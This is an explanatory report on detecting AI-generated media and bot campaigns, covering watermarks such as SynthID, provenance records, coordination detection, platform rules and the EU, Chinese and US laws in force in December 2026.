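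Hashmi and colleagues tried to certify images that carry no provenance record. Their software tests whether known generators can closely reproduce a picture. It certifies the picture as authentic only if none can, with a threshold set so that at most 1% of generated images pass. Otherwise it gives no verdict, because somebody could have made the picture with one of those generators. Among 3,000 images from Reddit, a generator from 2022 failed to reproduce 1,116, or 37%. Generators from 2024 failed on only 55 to 79, less than 3%. As generators improve, software can certify fewer real pictures from their appearance, so signing pictures at the moment of capture will probably matter more.

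### Adoption by AI companies

Google says more than 180 billion pieces of content carried its SynthID watermark by October 2026 (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). Google's partners in the scheme include OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. On 7 October, Google opened a public website for checking files (Kohli, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026). The checker covers four companies (Rijo, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, 2026) and is due to cover Apple's models "soon" (Romero, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, 2026).

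The 180 billion figure reflects extensive cooperation by large companies, but it doesn't measure what share of AI-generated media carries a mark. If the checker finds no mark, the file may still be AI-generated, because it could have come from a company outside the scheme or from an open-weight model.

OpenAI attaches Content Credentials to the images its tools generate and began adding SynthID watermarks to them in May 2026. It runs a web page where anyone can upload an image or audio file to check for either signal.

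Text watermarks came later, except in Gemini, where Google has used one since 2024. Anthropic marks text from every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026, the day the European Union's marking rules took effect. *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the marks apply worldwide and that older models will follow. OpenAI is adding the textGrain watermark by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU. Businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models can switch it on. Only researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves can use the detector.

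Each company uses its own keys for text and there is no shared detector, so a platform that wanted to check a post would have to ask each company in turn. Even a correct result can mislead, because a mark can appear on a person's own writing after Claude has edited it (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*). A real shopkeeper's complaint about a tax could get the same label as posts from the company's two hundred invented shopkeepers if she had a chatbot tidy it up.

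### What an imperfect mark can still achieve

Menczer's public statements on watermarks have changed in emphasis. In their 2023 paper, he, Augenstein and sixteen others predicted that watermarks would "be easy for malicious actors to bypass". In February 2026, writing alone in Stuff, he urged AI companies and social media platforms to adopt watermarking standards "more aggressively" and to recognise and label marked content.

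The two positions are compatible. Although the 2023 paper expressed doubts, it also called for every promising effort to limit the harm. In 2026 Menczer presented watermarks as one measure among several, alongside data access for researchers, coordination detection and limits on paying for fake engagement. He wanted to raise the "cost, risk and visibility" of manipulation, which a watermark can do even if it doesn't stop a determined operator. In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, Srinivasan (2024) set the similar goal of making evasion hard enough that most AI-generated content remains identifiable, but expected watermarks to be of limited use in high-stakes settings.

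Fox8 shows why that modest goal might be worth pursuing. Its operator did not filter out ChatGPT's refusals, so he quite possibly would not have tried to evade a watermark either. If OpenAI had watermarked ChatGPT's text in 2023, investigators with a detector could have pooled each account's posts and tested them, without waiting for an account to post a refusal. But OpenAI's current watermarking would probably miss a similar botnet, because automated accounts normally reach a model through the developer service, where the watermark is optional. An operator who worried about the watermark could also switch to an open-weight model.

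Watermarks may be more useful for measuring how much AI content is in circulation. Susser and colleagues compare this to testing wastewater, which shows how far a disease has spread in a town without identifying who has it. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 passages on a platform carry a watermark, and the detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 890 passages, 90 of them by mistake, and miss 200. Those errors would be serious if a platform punished people based on individual flags, but a researcher who knows the error rates can use the 890 flags to calculate the true total of 1,000.

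That would partly answer the question OSoMe asked when it announced the commentary, about how much AI-generated junk is already out there. The estimate would miss text from models that don't add watermarks, and it would be too low if people had edited much of the watermarked text. Researchers would also need access to the AI companies' detectors and large samples of posts from the platforms.

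## What can platforms and governments do, and what have they done?

A watermark or provenance record has no effect on social media unless someone acts on it. Governments can regulate how content is made, for example by requiring AI companies to refuse certain requests and mark what their products generate. They can also regulate how it spreads by setting conditions on what platforms recommend, pay for or leave up. Platforms can also set such conditions themselves.

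Rules on producing AI content work best on companies that keep control of their models. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had broken up a Chinese campaign that used ChatGPT to write posts meant to sway American opinion on tariffs, AI policy and data centres, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*. The publisher of an open-weight model can't stop a campaign this way, because it doesn't see how people use their copies and can't take them back. Augenstein and colleagues wrote in 2023 that "bad actors using open-source models will not be bound by regulation".

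But those bad actors still need an audience, and a few platforms control access to most of it. A rule on how posts spread applies regardless of what software produced them, which also makes it more intrusive, since it affects people who have never used a chatbot. The rule also depends on companies that may profit from the problem. Schroeder and colleagues point out that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that a platform's revenue depends on, and that users often can't tell a sophisticated bot from a person, so they don't know when to leave in protest.

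### Proof of provenance as a condition of reach

Augenstein and colleagues cite the commentary for the idea that proof of provenance could be required to reach many people. They give the idea one sentence and don't say who would demand the proof, what would count as proof, or what would happen to posts without it.

Suppose a woman with 300 followers posts a video of a flooded polling station on the morning of an election, and the platform's software is about to recommend it to hundreds of thousands of strangers. Under the rule, the software pauses recommendations at, say, 10,000 views and checks for a provenance record. If a camera signed the video, recommendations resume. If an AI company signed it, the platform adds a label or stops recommending it. If there is no record, the post stays up and her followers can still share it, but the platform won't recommend it until she or a reviewer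 finds other evidence that it is genuine.

This rule might have limited the spread of the false video of James Talarico. A pause at 10,000 views would have stopped it at about 1% of the audience it reached within a day. But the same pause could also hold back the polling station video until after the polls close, if a reviewer doesn't clear it until the next morning.

A US government that imposed such a pause would probably face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment broadly protects anonymous political speech, and according to The Regulatory Review, courts have been sceptical of disclosure requirements that discourage protected expression. A platform could adopt the rule voluntarily without facing that challenge, but the woman with the video would be no better off.

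Schroeder and colleagues warn that real-identity policies endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, and that millions of people online have no identity documents. They suggest letting people post as "verified-yet-anonymous" users. An outside body could, for instance, confirm that an account belongs to a real person without telling the platform who that person is. This would make large botnets harder to build, but it wouldn't show whether a video posted by a verified user is authentic.

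A record that a video was made with AI doesn't show that the poster meant to deceive anyone, since the video may be open satire. Schroeder and colleagues add that AI tools could help people with little time or weak language skills take part in public debate, as long as they disclose the tools and don't impersonate anyone. A rule against recommending anything made with AI would penalise these people too. It would be fairer to require only that posters declare how they made the content.

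The publishing platform Medium has a stricter policy. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, studied the rules of 40 social media platforms and found that Medium allows fully AI-generated articles but excludes them from algorithmic promotion and wider distribution. This policy regulates spread in practice, but Medium has to identify the AI-written articles itself, using software and human reviewers. A provenance rule would instead require posters to prove where their content came from, which is workable for photographs and video but much less so for text.

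The cost of checking depends mostly on how many posts lack a record, since software can verify a signature almost instantly. If a platform has 100 million posts a day and one in 10,000 reaches the threshold, it has 10,000 posts to check each day. If 9,000 of those have no record and each takes a reviewer ten minutes, the platform needs about 190 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day. A large company could afford this, but a small one probably couldn't.

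The threshold also leaves a gap, because an operator with two hundred accounts can post two hundred versions of a video and keep each one just below 10,000 views. Together, the versions could collect almost two million views without triggering a check. The platform has to look at the accounts as a group to notice this.

### Finding accounts that act together

Software that detects coordination between accounts starts from a trace of their behaviour, such as the links they share. Suppose 1,000 links are circulating and two accounts each share ten of them. If both chose independently and at random, they would have 0.1 links in common on average, and the chance of sharing six or more of the same links would be about one in 30 billion. The software connects pairs of accounts whose overlap is that unlikely, then looks for clusters of connected accounts. It can do the same with hashtags, reposts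 or posting times.

Two real supporters of the same football club may easily share the same six match reports in a week, so the software has to give popular links less weight. Genuine campaigns are harder to allow for. If a trade association asks its members to post about a new tax on Monday morning, two hundred real shopkeepers may look much like two hundred invented by a company. Grassroots activity often comes in bursts, a problem that Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge. A platform would be wise to treat a cluster as a reason to investigate, not as proof of deception.

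The method works whether or not the operator uses an open-weight model, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a post is true. Schroeder and colleagues especially emphasize the second advantage because they don't want platforms or regulators to become arbiters of truth.

AI swarms may weaken detection by varying their wording and posting times. In his Stuff article, Menczer argues that accounts with a shared objective still leave unnatural patterns in their timing, how they move through a network and how their stories develop. His group is designing methods to find these patterns. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to respond by training swarms to imitate real grassroots movements. They want defenders to practise on simulated swarms because outsiders can't observe how a real one makes decisions.

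### The remedies proposed in 2026

Menczer wants platforms to use coordination detection, and so do Schroeder and colleagues, who would have it scan live traffic continuously, under legal mandates and with public audits. They recognise that a government could use a badly designed mandate to punish platforms it dislikes. As an alternative, they suggest commercial pressure, such as removing platforms that don't comply from app stores or advertising markets.

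Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let users hide them or move them down their feeds. A swarm could abuse this system by reporting its human opponents as bots. Menczer's proposal that platforms label watermarked content is simpler.

Several proposals concern money. Menczer would restrict payments for inauthentic engagement. Schroeder and colleagues would also have platforms discount such engagement when ranking posts, publish audited figures on bot traffic and perhaps charge a symbolic subscription fee. A fee of one dollar a month is trivial for most people but would cost the operator of 10,000 accounts $10,000 a month. These measures seem well suited to botnets like fox8, which apparently existed to make money. They would do less against a campaign with a government's budget, which could easily afford the fee.

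Menczer calls regulation that gives researchers access to platform data "a first step", and the other remedies would probably be hard to evaluate without it. Schroeder and colleagues want to go further and create an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, non-governmental organisations and international institutions. It would set common standards of evidence and publish verified reports of incidents, which national regulators could use to justify penalties.

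Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that AI agents could post openly labelled counter-messages where manipulation gets through, which they describe as perhaps the most perilous of their ideas. A government could use the same agents to suppress dissent, so the group would allow them only under independent oversight and only against verified manipulation.

### What platforms' rules cover

Gao and colleagues collected 2,518 web pages from the 40 platforms between April and June 2025 and analysed the passages about AI-generated content. Twenty-seven platforms described how they govern such content, while the other 13 relied on their general rules. The most common approach, used by 25 platforms, was to apply existing bans, such as those on impersonation and scams, to AI-generated material. Eighteen had a policy on disclosure or labels, six limited how users could earn money from AI content,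 and five restricted posting or sharing it in other ways. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, bans AI-generated content almost completely.

The disclosure rules have large gaps. OnlyFans and Pixabay require users to disclose all AI-generated content, but Facebook, Instagram, Threads, YouTube, TikTok and Vimeo generally require it only for realistic content that could mislead people. In practice, this usually means images, audio and video. A written complaint from an invented shopkeeper would normally need no label, even though an astroturfing campaign needs only text.

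Thirteen platforms said they add labels automatically, and nine said they look for signals left by the AI generator, such as watermarks or Content Credentials. Only Pinterest and Vimeo described an appeal process for people whose own work gets an AI label by mistake. Five platforms said they penalise users who repeatedly fail to disclose AI content.

Gao and colleagues studied published rules, and they concede that platforms may act differently in practice. Their search for AI-related terms would also have missed older, general rules against fake accounts, which may matter more for astroturfing.

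Menczer wrote in February 2026 that platforms had "relaxed or eliminated" moderation while paying users for engaging content, whether real or AI-generated. He added that researchers had lost the data they needed to detect manipulation, and that the US government had dismantled federal programmes against hostile campaigns and cut research funding. Members of Congress know little more than the researchers, and in October 2025 some of them wrote to the platforms to ask for figures on how common bots were.

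### The law in December 2026

The European Union, China and the United States have imposed duties on different parties. The table draws on the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, The Regulatory Review, and Gao and colleagues.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, marking | Companies that offer AI systems in the EU | Mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them |
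| EU AI Act, disclosure | Organisations and professionals who use AI systems | Visibly label deepfakes, and text on public matters unless it has had human review and someone takes editorial responsibility |
| EU Digital Services Act | Large platforms | Assess risks such as coordinated manipulation every year and give vetted researchers data |
| China's labelling measures | Those who make or distribute AI-generated content | Label AI-generated content of every kind in public online spaces |
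| US state bot laws, including California's | People who operate automated accounts | Identify the accounts as automated |
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish content | Criminal penalties for non-consensual deepfakes |

The AI Act's marking and disclosure duties took effect as planned on 2 August 2026. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave companies whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, an extension that has now expired. A company that breaks the marking rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although smaller companies get some relief.

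The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who is exempt from these duties, though the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means. Platforms that merely carry other people's content have no obligations under the Act, but the Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels. Someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media doesn't have to label it. But regular income makes the activity professional, so a user who is regularly paid for engagement with their deepfakes would presumably have to label them.

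The Act covers finished AI systems even if they are open source, but a developer who publishes only an open-weight model doesn't have to build in a watermark. A propagandist can therefore use a legally published model to build unmarked bots. The propagandist would probably be breaking the law, because the Commission counts AI bots on social networks among the systems that must tell people they are AI. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU if their intended audience is inside it. These rules won't deter operators the authorities can't identify.

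So far, the evidence of compliance is mostly promises. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed a voluntary code on marking and labelling, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not X, TikTok or Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show in another way that they do.

National authorities will do most of the enforcement, and many have barely begun. Poland's AI office started work on 28 October and was the first national enforcement body of its kind in the EU to be fully set up, according to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The article also reported that officials were still writing common technical standards for marking and detection.

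The Digital Services Act comes closer to regulating how content spreads, because it binds the platforms themselves. It requires them to assess the risk of manipulation, but it doesn't require content to have a known provenance before it can reach a wide audience. It also gives vetted researchers a right of access to platform data, which is one of the remedies Menczer wants. In 2026 he complained that researchers no longer have the data, which suggests that this right hasn't made up for the free access Twitter once offered.

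Gao and colleagues describe China as the only country with nationwide rules that require labels on all types of AI-generated content wherever people can see it online. They did not study how well platforms or users comply.

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI-run influence campaigns. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write binding rules on AI in campaign communications and said only that its existing ban on misrepresentation applies to any technology. The commission's authority covers candidates and their agents, so it can't act against a foreign government or a private company that runs fake accounts from abroad.

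State laws mostly bind the people who post or run accounts, so they are weak against anyone anonymous or overseas. Texas has had a law on political deepfakes since 2019, but it did not prevent the Talarico video, which researchers linked to a Russian campaign. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Its targets include the bot disclosure laws, according to The Regulatory Review. Two months later, the White House recommended against creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

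Federal prosecutors can still act case by case. In July 2024 the Justice Department disrupted a Kremlin-backed bot farm on X whose AI-generated personas included two supposed Americans, "Sue Williamson" and "Ricardo Abbott". The department has pursued foreign bot operations under economic emergency and money laundering laws, which Congress did not write with social media in mind.

The Take It Down Act also targets individuals, but its best-known apparent success came about because a critical service provider had stopped working with MrDeepFakes, the largest site for AI-generated pornography. The site closed as a result in May 2025, after the Act passed.
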